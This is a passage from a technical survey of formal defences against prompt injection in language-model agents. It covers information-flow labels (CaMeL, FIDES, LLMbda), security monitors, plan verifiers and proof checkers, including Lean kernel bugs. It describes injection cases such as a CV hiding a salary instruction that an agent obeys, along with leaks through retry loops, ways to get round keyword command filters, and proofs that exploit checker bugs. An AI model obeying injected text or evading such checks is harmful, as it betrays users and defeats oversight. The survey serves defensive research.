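In 2023, Willison proposed the *dual-model* or dual-LLM pattern as a way around this. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. The calling program stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model can pass those variables to tools without reading their contents.

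CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, has the privileged model write a program from the user's request before any untrusted data is read. According to Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026), each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on these records. (CaMeL calls the records "capabilities", but this report calls them labels.) Because the program already exists, an email can't add a step to it, but it can still affect the values. For example, an invoice with a fraudulent account number could redirect a payment the program was always going to make. The policies are meant to prevent this. CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and Garby and colleagues note that its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

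FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, hides data more selectively. When a tool returns a result, the planner checks whether the result's label may flow to the label of the conversation. If it may, the model sees the result. If not, the planner stores it in a fresh variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To summarise three emails for a colleague, the model issues these calls:

```
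read_emails(number = 3)                                  -- result hidden in #emails
query_llm("Summarize ...", input = #emails)              -- result hidden in #summary
send_message(to = colleague, message = #summary)
```

Before a consequential call, FIDES checks that the decision to make it came from a trusted conversation. For calls that send data out, it can also check that every recipient is allowed to read the data. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

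The theorem about FIDES concerns *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. If g is the combined effect of one run's tool calls on the stored data, explicit secrecy requires that d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂). It doesn't compare g with the effect of the tool calls the agent would have made if the secret had been different. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would in effect forbid any public tool call after a secret read, which they found too restrictive. They also assume a deterministic model.

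Explicit secrecy allows some leaks because the formal model keeps the conversation fixed when d₁ changes to d₂. Suppose the language model reads a balance of 1500 and types it into an email to an outsider. Then g is the function "add 1500 to the outbox", which has the same public effect on every datastore, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. FIDES would still block this email because the typed argument has the secret label of the conversation. The label checks therefore prevent some leaks that the theorem does not rule out, although the choice and order of tool calls can still reveal something about a secret.

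A FIDES policy may also let a trusted action use a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, since such an answer carries at most one bit. To support this, labels include a type, with bool below enumerations and enumerations below strings. But in any lattice, joining a label with itself gives the same label, so the label can't track how many answers were combined. A value computed from eight yes-or-no answers can therefore carry eight bits under a label meant for one. A program that relies on small answers needs a separate limit on how many it accepts.

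The trust assumptions also differ. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists the user, the planner's model and the tools as trusted in CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems. Garby and colleagues' main theorem applies to every model whose responses follow a distribution that depends only on the conversation.

### A leak from an assignment that never runs

Labels that a program updates as it runs can miss a leak, because part of the information lies in what the program did not do. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL's label tracking. It is a version of a program that Fenton described in 1974:

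```
a := true
b := true
if balance > 1000:  a := false
if a:               b := false
if b:               email("the customer is rich")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment actually runs. Here is what happens for two balances:

| After this line | Balance 1500 | Balance 200 |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > 1000: a := false` | a is false and secret | a is true and public |
| `if a: b := false` | b is true and public | b is false and public |
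| `if b: email(...)` | the email goes out | no email |

When the balance is 1500, this secret value makes the program skip `b := false`, but `b` keeps its public label because nothing was assigned to it. The final test therefore looks harmless, and the email reveals that the balance is above 1000.

One remedy is to examine both branches before running the program, as a static checker can. Another is the *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule, which Garby and colleagues take from Austin and Flanagan and call "no-high-upgrade". This rule stops the program whenever a decision based on a secret is about to change a public variable. The program now stops at `a := false` if the balance is 1500 and runs to the end if it is 200. Neither run sends the email, but anyone who can tell that the program stopped early still learns one bit about the balance.

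### A leak through the retry loop

Leaking one bit may be acceptable if the attacker can't repeat the leak. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed programs, and the labels don't cover this loop. A secret can affect whether an attempt fails, and that outcome can affect the next attempt.

Suppose the balance is a whole number from 0 to 1023. An attempt runs the line `if balance > k: email("hello")` with k = 511. CaMeL blocks an email whose sending depends on a secret, so the policy stops this attempt if and only if the balance is above 511. The loop then tries k = 767 if the attempt was stopped and k = 255 if it wasn't. Ten attempts reveal the exact balance, even though each one leaks only the one bit that the usual security definitions allow. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the problem, but without a formal guarantee.

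Girrens and Wang avoid the loop. Their system calls the planner once per request and checks the finished plan. If the check fails, the request fails, and the system doesn't tell the planner why. Garby and colleagues keep retries but put the loop inside the labelled language. Their agent first tries its program on an artificial state that contains no real data, and runs it on the real state only after it works on the artificial one.

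### LLMbda's labelled conversations

LLMbda, the calculus of Garby and colleagues, makes the conversation part of the program's state and labels both the conversation and every value. In the basic version, a label is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret, so the empty set means trusted and public. The order ⊑ is inclusion, and the join ⊔ is union.

The semantics also keeps a label *pc*, short for program counter, which records what has influenced the decision to run the current code. It starts as the empty set and contains S inside a branch that depends on the balance. Four constructs handle the conversation. In the table, `l : c` is a conversation c with label l.

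| Construct | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `send v` | pc ⊑ l | `l : c` becomes `l ⊔ n : c + v`, where n is the label of v |
| `recv` | pc ⊑ l | Append a response r, which has probability M(c)(r); parse r and run the result with pc = l |
| `fork e` | none | Run e, keep its value, then restore `l : c` |
| `clear` | pc ⊑ l | `l : c` becomes an empty conversation with label pc |

The shorthand `@p` sends p and then receives. The parsed response runs with pc = l, so any code the model writes after reading a secret runs as secret code and can't change anything public, whatever it contains. The theorems therefore make no assumption about the parser.

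The condition on `send` prevents a conversation from leaking a secret through a message that is never sent, just as a variable can leak one through an assignment that never runs. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, the program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, it then tells the model to set x to true. In either case, it then asks for x. Without the condition, when the secret is false, the conversation would receive no secret message and remain public, yet the answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda stops the run in which the secret is true when the program tries to send the message that changes x.

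The dual-model pattern becomes a short program:

```
quarantine p  =  fork (clear; @p)
```

Suppose p contains an untrusted email and the main conversation is trusted. `fork` saves the main conversation and `clear` starts an empty one. Sending p gives the new conversation the label {U}, so the answer also gets {U}. When the fork ends, the main conversation returns with its old label, and the program holds an untrusted answer that its planning model has never read.

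Zhou and colleagues get a similar effect in Haskell by wrapping an agent call so that it returns a labelled value, using LIO, a library for information-flow control. The inner agent can keep its tools because LIO restricts what it can do after reading untrusted data. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) add disposable branches to ordinary agent loops. A branch can return one value from a fixed set, but a malicious email may still make it choose the wrong one. They describe their guarantee as authorised and audited release, "not general noninterference".

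### Noninterference for random programs that may stop

The simple definition of noninterference does not fit LLMbda, because model responses are random and runs may stop at a failed check or go on forever. Garby and colleagues need a version that tolerates differences only in whether a run finishes. They first required equal distributions among the runs that finish, but a small example shows why this is wrong.

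Suppose the model outputs a payment amount of 40 with probability 0.6 and 400 with probability 0.4. If the amount is 400 and the balance is above 1000, the program gets stuck.

| Final result | Balance 200 | Balance 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Payment of 400 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No result | 0 | 0.4 |

The balance affects only whether the program finishes, so the definition should accept this program. Yet among runs that finish, the probability of paying 40 is 0.6 for the lower balance and 1 for the higher one.

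The definition that works uses *subdistributions*, which are distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one. The missing part is the probability of getting no result. Two subdistributions μ and ν are *compatible* if there is a third, ω, that is at least as large as both for every result:

```
μ(q) ≤ ω(q)  and  ν(q) ≤ ω(q)  for every result q,    and    Σ ω(q) ≤ 1
```

In the example, ω can give 0.6 to the payment of 40 and 0.4 to the payment of 400. If a higher balance swapped the two probabilities, ω would have to give each payment at least 0.6. The total would be at least 1.2, which is more than 1, so the distributions would not be compatible.

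*Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, or TIPNI, requires that when two starting points look the same to an observer, the distributions of their results, as that observer sees them, are compatible. Garby and colleagues derived the definition from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki, then found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same condition for a simpler language. They prove that every LLMbda program without the relabelling construct described below satisfies TIPNI for every observer, even if the program runs code written by the model. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, and the interpreter that calls the model also has a checked correctness theorem.

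### The proof by skipping

Proving TIPNI requires finding ω. Smith and Alpízar obtained it by deleting all the secret parts of a program and running the rest. Garby and colleagues can't do this in advance for LLMbda programs, because the model may not have written the code yet. They therefore define a second semantics that skips secret parts as execution reaches them.

The skipping semantics is defined for a fixed observer who sees labels up to m. It follows the ordinary rules as long as labels stay within m. When a label goes beyond m, the semantics skips the computation that would follow and returns an empty record with that label. For example, if the function in an application has a secret label, the semantics never runs the function's body.

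Let μ₀ and μ₁ be what the observer sees for two balances in the ordinary semantics, and let ω₀ and ω₁ be what the observer sees for the same balances in the skipping semantics. The proof has three parts.

1. μ₀ ≤ ω₀ and μ₁ ≤ ω₁. A secret computation can't change anything the observer sees, but it may get stuck or never end. Skipping it can only make a visible result more likely.
2. ω₀ = ω₁. The two runs differ only in secrets, and the skipping semantics never acts on those.
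3. The probabilities in ω₀ add up to at most one.

So μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁, and ω₀ is the subdistribution that the definition requires.

Compatibility also limits how much the results can reveal. Write div(μ) for the probability of getting no result, and let Δ be half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all results q. For each result, |μ(q) − ν(q)| is at most (ω(q) − μ(q)) + (ω(q) − ν(q)). Adding these up gives

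```
Δ(μ, ν)  ≤  ( div(μ) + div(ν) ) / 2
```

Leakage is therefore at most the average probability of getting no result. In the example with payments of 40 and 400, the leakage and this average both equal 0.2. If the program always finishes, both are zero and the two distributions are the same.

This bound assumes that the observer cannot see when a run produces no result, but the LLMbda interpreter reports a failed check as an error. For an observer who recognises stopped runs, the same calculation gives the larger of the two probabilities instead of their average, which is 0.4 in the example. Someone who deploys such a program should therefore also hide errors from outsiders, or at least make sure they are rare.

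The definition also covers only final results. Askarov and colleagues showed in 2008 that a program with intermediate outputs can satisfy termination-insensitive noninterference and still leak much more than one bit. For instance, it could send an outsider the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and get stuck when it reaches the balance. LLMbda assigns no result to this run, so TIPNI doesn't cover the messages. Garby and colleagues represent tools as functions inside the program, and list the lack of general interaction with outside tools as a limitation.

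### Endorsement

Under these rules, the payment assistant can't pay anyone if `pay` requires trusted arguments. The payee comes from an untrusted email, and comparing it with the approved list does not change its label. The programmer needs *endorsement*, an explicit step that relabels untrusted data as trusted.

In LLMbda, `endorse t e` takes a target label t and an expression e. The result keeps e's value and gets the label

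```
pc  ⊔  ⟨ trust part of t,  secrecy part of e's label ⟩
```

So endorsement never removes S. It also has no effect in code that runs because of untrusted data, since pc then contains U and so does the result. For example, if a malicious email makes the model write its own `endorse`, that code runs with U in pc, so its result is still untrusted.

The same rule affects the order in which the assistant must do things. The natural version tests the payee first and endorses it inside the branch. But the test depends on untrusted data, so inside the branch pc contains U and the payment fails. The version that works endorses first and then tests the trusted copy:

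```
let p = endorse [] payee in
if p is on the approved list then pay p else refuse
```

The label `[]` marks data as trusted and public. The copy p is briefly trusted whatever it contains, so the programmer must ensure that it can't reach any sensitive tool before the test.

A test like this also limits the attacker's influence. If a program accepts only n different values, an attacker can choose at most log₂ n bits of a trusted action. Suppose the assistant has 20 approved payees and accepts amounts up to 500 in whole cents. That allows 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 possible payments, or about 20 bits. This is much less influence than an arbitrary text would give, but the attacker can still choose the worst of the million payments. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of such bounds to future work. They also describe a version of endorsement that marks each endorsed value and refuses to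 endorse it again, so that an attacker can't build one endorsement on another.

Their second theorem, *insulated* TIPNI, covers programs that use endorsement. Every program satisfies TIPNI for observers who can see data of any trust level but only up to some level of secrecy, however often the program endorses data and whatever the attacker puts into the untrusted inputs. In the payment assistant, a careless endorsement could send money to the wrong supplier but could not reveal the balance to that supplier, apart from what the supplier might infer from a run that stops. If the prompt had contained the balance, the payee would have the label {U, S}, endorsement would leave {S}, and a `pay` that requires public arguments would reject the payee.

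No comparable guarantee holds for trust. Garby and colleagues let the planning model write endorsements, even for account numbers it has never seen, because a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. The only two injected attacks that succeeded in their tests replaced the contents of such a file.

### A model service that remembers

TIPNI holds for any response distribution M, so it holds even if the model is malicious. But M(c)(r) takes only the current conversation c and the response r, so a response can't depend on earlier conversations that the program has closed or cleared. A service that runs the model with memory across conversations violates this assumption.

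Suppose a provider keeps notes on each customer and uses them in later conversations. Consider this program:

```
fork (clear; @("Please remember that my balance is " + balance))
fork (clear; @("What is my balance?"))
```

LLMbda labels the first conversation secret and discards it. The second conversation starts empty and receives only public text, so LLMbda labels its answer public and lets the program send it to anyone. According to the theorem, the answer has the same distribution for every balance, but with this service the answer is the balance itself.

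The proof fails at the step μ₀ ≤ ω₀. The skipping semantics leaves out secret computations on the assumption that they can't affect anything public. Here they change the provider's notes, which affect a public answer. Odersky and colleagues make the same assumption for the local model in TACIT, where the infrastructure has to ensure that the service is stateless.

The service can leak the balance without remembering any text. Suppose it accepts 100 requests a day and then returns an error. Inside a secret conversation, the program makes 100 requests if the balance is above 1000 and none otherwise. A later public request then fails exactly when the balance is above 1000. The proof of claim C in the first section allowed responses to depend on the call number, because the assistant makes the same calls for every balance. In LLMbda programs, the number of calls may depend on a secret, so the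 distribution of responses must not depend on the call number either.

Some irregularities are harmless, such as a provider randomly picking one of two models each morning and using it all day. Responses on the same day are then correlated, but TIPNI holds for each model, and averaging the two versions of ω gives one that works for the mixture. This argument requires that the choice of model not depend on the secret.

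A programmer could drop the assumption by treating the service's memory as labelled state. Its label would be the join of the labels on everything the program has ever sent, and every response would receive that label. This would be safe, but after one secret message all later responses would be labelled secret, and `fork` and `clear` would no longer help. Using a separate account for secret conversations is more practical, provided that the provider keeps the accounts apart.

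Memory that the calling program manages is easier to handle. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a command shell for agents that stores a label with each file. A later command that reads the file inherits its restrictions, even in a new conversation. Girrens and Wang's system likewise keeps labels on stored results, and it shows later planners only descriptions of those results. Neither approach can label notes that a provider stores where the program cannot read them.

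### Measuring flow inside the model

All these systems assume that any part of a model call's input may influence any part of its output. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) object that this makes labels spread until they block useful work. Any word in a prompt may slightly affect any word of the response, so they consider noninterference too strong a target for agents based on language models and propose measuring how much information flows instead.

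Their method takes a fixed prompt and selects a passage in it. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. GIF considers small random changes to the numbers for the selected passage and estimates how much the model's output reveals about those changes. The exact quantity is too expensive to compute, so GIF replaces the model near this prompt with a linear function plus random noise, for which there is a formula:

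```
information  =  ½ log₂ det( I + τ A Aᵀ )
```

A describes how strongly the output reacts to changes in each direction, and τ is the size of the changes. If the output reacts to changes in only one direction, with strength a, the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + τa²), which is 1 bit when τa² = 3 and 2 bits when τa² = 15.

In one example, an agent screens job applications under a system prompt that requires five years of experience. The CV of an applicant with two years contains a hidden instruction to recommend a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the rest. A policy could use these figures to reject the recommendation, since most of the measured flow comes from untrusted text.

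Štorek and colleagues prove in Lean that, under certain regularity conditions, GIF does not underestimate local flow in the limit of small changes. They say the proof does not verify any deployed model. Local flow can be small even when an answer reveals something about a secret. Suppose a model answers "low funds" for balances below 100 and "enough funds" otherwise. At a balance of 1500, small changes may have almost no effect on the answer, so GIF may report almost no flow. The answer still reveals that the balance is at least 100. Noninterference compares any two balances, however far apart, so it would rule out this leak.

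LLMbda gives the whole response the label of the whole conversation, so it does not rely on a response being independent of part of its prompt. Nobody expects that independence from a single model call, which is why the objection to noninterference is convincing there. LLMbda also lets the programmer keep conversations apart. This approach requires extra model calls and sometimes blocks legitimate work. A measurement could reduce both problems, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests replacing hard labels with estimates of how much information an output carries. But a program that marks a response as public because an estimate was low has declassified it, and the secrecy theorem no longer covers what happens to the response.

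## Checking each response: monitors, proof checkers and randomised checkers

The label on a response must cover anything the model might have returned, so a sensible answer and a malicious one get the same label. A check can tell them apart because it examines the answer that arrived. For example, it is easy to verify that a payment of 40 to the plumber is within the rules, even though nobody can predict which payment the model will propose.

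A check is *sound* if everything it accepts has the required property, and *complete* if it accepts everything that has the property. If a program acts only on responses the check accepts, soundness alone guarantees that every response it acts on has the property, whatever the model returns. With a bad model, the check rejects more responses and the program gets less done, but the guarantee still holds.

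### Security automata

The simplest monitor runs alongside a program and stops it just before a forbidden step. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes such monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton consists of a countable set Q of states, a set Q₀ of initial states, a countable set I of input symbols that represent the program's steps, and a transition function δ, which gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. The automaton starts with Q₀ as its current set of states. Before each step s of the program, it computes

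```
new set  =  union of δ(q, s) over all q in the current set
```

If the new set is empty, the monitor stops the program before it takes the step. Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and "file read" has no transition for sending.

For the payment assistant, one automaton can enforce both claim A and claim B. Its state is a counter, and each line below gives a permitted step, its condition and its effect on the counter:

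```
calls := 0 at the start

call(p)             if calls < 3                                    →  calls := calls + 1
pay(payee, amount)  if payee is on the list and 0 < amount ≤ 500    →  no change
tell_user(text)     always                                          →  no change
```

An attempted payment of 600 matches no line, so the monitor ends the run before the money leaves the account. A monitor for claim A alone needs only one state, because the rule for a payment doesn't depend on earlier events. The monitor enforces A on any program, including one a model has just written, whereas the invariant proof in the first section established A for only one program.

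This works only if the monitor receives every relevant step, the program can't alter the monitor's state, and the monitor can stop the program. It is often hard to be sure of the first condition. Schneider notes, about the rule against sending, that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, if the assistant could also set up a standing order at the bank, the line for `pay` would not cover it.

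### Why stopping enforces only safety properties

A monitor's decision can depend only on the steps so far. Suppose a policy permits a run σ but forbids one of its beginnings, σ′. The program might end at σ′, so the monitor must stop it before then, which also prevents σ. A policy that a monitor enforces exactly must therefore permit every beginning of a permitted run. The monitor must also act after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must have a forbidden finite beginning. These two conditions define a safety property.

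A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce the rule "every payment is followed by a message to the user" without preventing all payments. A run that ends just after a payment violates the rule, but it would satisfy the rule if it continued and sent the message. Once the monitor lets a payment through, it cannot make the program send that message.

Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. "The user gets a message within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because the violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, since the clock keeps running. Schneider points out that such a rule becomes enforceable if the limit is measured in program steps instead of seconds. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks.

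Claim C compares runs, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce exactly that claim. It can enforce a stricter rule about single runs that implies Claim C. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule is one such rule, and it also stops some programs that would have leaked nothing.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study a stronger kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert its own. They require that its output always satisfy the policy and that it leave unchanged any run that already does.

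An edit automaton can enforce the rule about messages by treating a payment and its message as one transaction:

| The program attempts | The monitor carries out | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(plumber, 40)` | nothing | the payment |
| `tell_user("Paid 40 to the plumber.")` | the payment, then the message | nothing |

If the program crashes between the two steps, no money moves and the rule still holds.

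Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every *infinite renewal property* for which one can decide whether a finite run is valid, provided that doing nothing is also valid. In such a property, an infinite run is valid if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. All safety properties meet this condition, and so do some liveness properties. The message rule meets it as long as each message comes before the next payment. But suppose the assistant runs forever and its payments overlap:

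```
pay₁, pay₂, message₁, pay₃, message₂, pay₄, message₃, ...
```

Every payment eventually gets its message, so the run is valid. But after the first step, at least one payment always lacks a message, so a monitor that waits until every payment so far has one would never release anything.

The theory also assumes that a monitor can pretend to have carried out an action, which isn't always possible. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have been sent. Likewise, the monitor can't hold back the payment if the assistant's message to the user must include the bank's confirmation number. Model calls have the same problem because the program usually needs the response before it can continue. The monitor must therefore judge a prompt when the program tries to send it, without waiting to see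 how the run turns out.

### Computability limits

A type checker checks a program before it runs, while a monitor checks it as it runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares what each can enforce in principle.

To enforce a policy exactly, a static check must decide for every program whether it complies. No algorithm can do this for the 500 limit. If a program runs an arbitrary computation and then calls `pay(plumber, 600)`, it violates the limit if and only if the computation finishes, so deciding compliance would solve the halting problem. Type checkers avoid having to decide this by also rejecting some compliant programs. A monitor can wait until the program attempts the payment, so it doesn't need to predict it.

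Every policy that a monitor can enforce is *co-recursively enumerable*. For such a policy, a search through a program's finite runs will eventually find any violation, but may run forever if there is none. Hamlen and colleagues show that this class also contains policies no real monitor can enforce, so it is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. Earlier work had treated it as an exact description.

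A third method, *program rewriting*, changes the program before it runs. The new program must satisfy the policy, and if the old one already did, the two must behave equivalently. Rewriting can enforce some policies that compare runs. In one of Hamlen and colleagues' examples, a program must behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. Even a monitor cannot decide whether an arbitrary program does this, but a rewriter can remove the file from every directory listing the program receives. For an agent that does not need the account balance, a rewriter could replace every balance lookup with zero. An agent that ignored the balance would behave as before, and one that would have leaked it no longer could, so there is no need to determine which kind of agent it is. However, if two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy "the program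 halts on at least one input".

### Checking a whole plan

If a monitor stops a run halfway, the earlier actions have already happened. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer therefore proposes that the model write its whole plan as data and that a verifier check the plan before any step runs. As in CaMeL, an email can't add a step to the finished plan. The verifier also covers plans that are themselves malicious because a tool's description contains hidden instructions or the user asks for something forbidden. One of Meijer's policies rejects any plan in which data from fetched emails can reach the body of a message to an outside address.

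A verifier can also check what a plan achieves. Suppose the user asks the model to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a plan with the single step `delete_file("*.txt")`, which deletes every text file. If the specification requires only that the two files are gone afterwards, this plan is correct. Meijer's remedy is a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same, but his code attaches it only to the tool:

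```
delete_file(pattern):   files that match the pattern are gone
                        files that do not match it are unchanged

delete_files():         foo.txt and bar.txt are gone
```

Contrary to what Meijer writes, the bad plan still passes, because the task's specification doesn't require notes.txt to stay unchanged. The specification needs its own line, "all files except foo.txt and bar.txt are unchanged", which makes the verifier reject the plan that uses `*.txt`. The condition on the tool is also necessary. Without it, the verifier couldn't prove that deleting foo.txt leaves other files unchanged, so even a plan that deletes the two files one by one would fail.

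A plan usually depends on results that don't exist yet. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on a talk by Meijer, gives a small example in Lean. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The proof rules for "this plan deletes nothing" include

```
NoDeletion(readFile path next)    if    NoDeletion(next s) for every string s
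```

No rule covers removing a file, so a plan that removes one has no proof. The quantifier over s means the proof holds for any file contents, just as the any-response reading covers any model response. The proof covers the plan but not the interpreter that carries it out, which could have a bug that deletes files while reading them.

For the payment assistant, a plan written before the invoice arrives can't contain the amount, but it can say to extract a payment x and call `pay(x)` only if x passes the test. The verifier then proves claim A for every x. Meijer accepts leaving such tests to run time and compares them to array bounds checks, which Java still performs when it runs verified code. In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer proposes writing business rules as Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules, and checking plans against them with an automatic solver.

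### Command strings and what commands do

Many agents act by writing commands for a shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer. A monitor that searches each command for forbidden words such as `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, can miss other commands that destroy data. Meijer's talk begins with a file he lost while using the coding agent Claude Code. The command that emptied it was written in the programming language Perl, so a filter for `rm` would have let it through.

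The policy is about effects, and the effect of a command depends on more than its text. Write ⟦c⟧(s) for the state of the computer after running command c in state s. A filter that accepts a set F of strings is sound if

```
for every c in F and every state s,   ⟦c⟧(s) satisfies the policy
```

A list of forbidden words almost never meets this condition. The shell can build a command from variables, decode it from other text or read it from a script. It can also run code in other programming languages, which have their own ways to delete a file. A harmless-looking command can change its effect if someone edits a script it runs. A list that forbids `rm` also blocks a command that only searches a manual for that word.

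A short list of permitted commands with fixed arguments can be sound, because someone can examine each one. A monitor that allows a wider range of commands should sit where their effects occur. On most systems, a program in any language must call the operating system to delete a file. A monitor at that point receives the actual file name and doesn't have to interpret the command. For the payment assistant, the monitor should sit at the connection to the bank.

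### Proof checkers

Some properties are too complicated to test directly, but a short program can check a proof of them. Milner and colleagues developed the standard design in the 1970s for a proof assistant called Edinburgh LCF. Theorems in LCF have an abstract type, `thm`, and only a small set of functions can create its values, one for each rule of logic. For example:

```
modus_ponens : thm → thm → thm      -- from "A implies B" and "A", construct "B"
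```

If the arguments don't fit the rule, the function fails. The rest of the system, including any procedure that searches for proofs, can create theorems only by calling these functions. The payment assistant's `Payment` type works the same way, since only `check` can construct a payment.

Lean also stores the finished proof as a data structure, called a *proof term*, that other programs can recheck. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A language model can write the term, and the kernel checks it the same way as any other.

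*Proof-carrying code*, which Necula introduced in 1997, applies this idea to programs. The producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys the consumer's policy. The consumer computes from the program text the statement that the proof must establish, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Suppose a model writes a new version of the payment assistant but tests for amounts up to 5,000. For claim A, the consumer would then need a proof of

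```
for every amount:   0 < amount ≤ 5000   implies   0 < amount ≤ 500
```

This is false, so no valid proof exists, however persuasive the model's explanation is. Changing the program after the proof is finished doesn't defeat the check either, because the consumer computes the statement to be proved from the program it is about to run. Laurent and Platzer use the same pattern in their main example. Their program prompts a model for code that meets a specification, prompts again for a proof, and treats the branch as a failure if the proof doesn't pass the checker.

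A failed check does not mean that the statement was false. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, measured how often this happens. They wrote formal specifications for 164 small programming problems, had experts review them, and asked models to prove that each specification accepts known correct results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models from late 2025 and earlier, completed all the proofs for only 50 problems. Most of the failures therefore came from the models' limited ability to write proofs, not from bad specifications. A program that relied on these models would often have rejected correct work, but it would not have accepted a false proof.

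### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Models have since become much better at writing proofs. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any integer n > 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took eleven days and has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Because Lean checks the proof, nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem holds.

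The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Later, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written, after cancelling a function on the wrong side of an equation. It found its mistake after another agent objected. Without the objection, agents might have wasted days on the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. The correctness of the result therefore rests on the checks that followed, not on the agents' reviews of one another.

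During the run, the platform checked each theorem separately and took the theorems it relied on as given, so two theorems that relied on each other could both pass without either being proved. Anthropic therefore rebuilt the whole proof as one project. The build fails if any step contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The team then used a tool called comparator to confirm that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate reference file. Comparator also reran the proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another language, accepted all of it.

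These precautions address real weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that Lean 4.33.1 marks as correct. It uses a text function that returns an empty string under Lean's logical definition but returns the original string when compiled. The two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof used an option that trusts compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this option as an extra axiom that the theorem depends on, and the build of the Claude proof would have failed on that axiom.

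The kernel can have bugs too. The release notes for Lean (2026) record one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, which checks proofs outside that process. Six days later, the developers of Lean fixed a worse bug that let someone prove any statement, even when comparator checked the proof. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying that Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the bug. Nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had also just fixed.

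The guarantee for every response therefore assumes that the checker is correct on every input, including inputs that a capable model has designed to break it. Ordinary mistakes in a proof rarely trigger an obscure bug, but a model that searches for any text the checker accepts may find such a bug. Lean's documentation recommends using comparator together with external checkers for high-risk cases, which include "unaligned AI", so that an attacker needs a single proof that they all wrongly accept.

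The formal statement must also be trusted. According to Lean's documentation, a check is meaningful only if the statement matches its intended meaning. This match is easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line, which was the only Lean code that people wrote for the project. An agent's task specification may be much longer, and a proof checker cannot determine whether it describes what the user wanted.

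### Questions without a validator

Mitchell and Wang (2026) object in *Agentic Interpretation* that generating an answer and then checking it works only where someone can build the checker. An engineer may want to know whether a closed-source component is safe, whether a newly reported vulnerability affects the version in use, or whether a call follows an undocumented convention. The evidence for such questions is in manuals, security notices and common practice, and much of it is hard to formalise.

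The proposed system divides the question into smaller claims and asks a model to assess each one. Each assessment rates the evidence for the claim and the evidence against it separately as absent, weak or strong. New evidence can raise these ratings but never lower them, and the program reassesses a claim only when a related assessment has changed. The system has not yet been built or tested.

Some properties of this design hold for every response. Each of the two levels can rise at most twice, so a claim's assessment can change at most four times. The seven claims in Mitchell and Wang's example can therefore change at most 28 times in total, and the analysis ends if every model call returns. But if the model misreads a manual, the program may record strong evidence for a false claim, and no later step is certain to correct it. The objection is right about questions such as whether an assessment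 is true. It limits where a sound check is possible, but it doesn't weaken the checks that exist.

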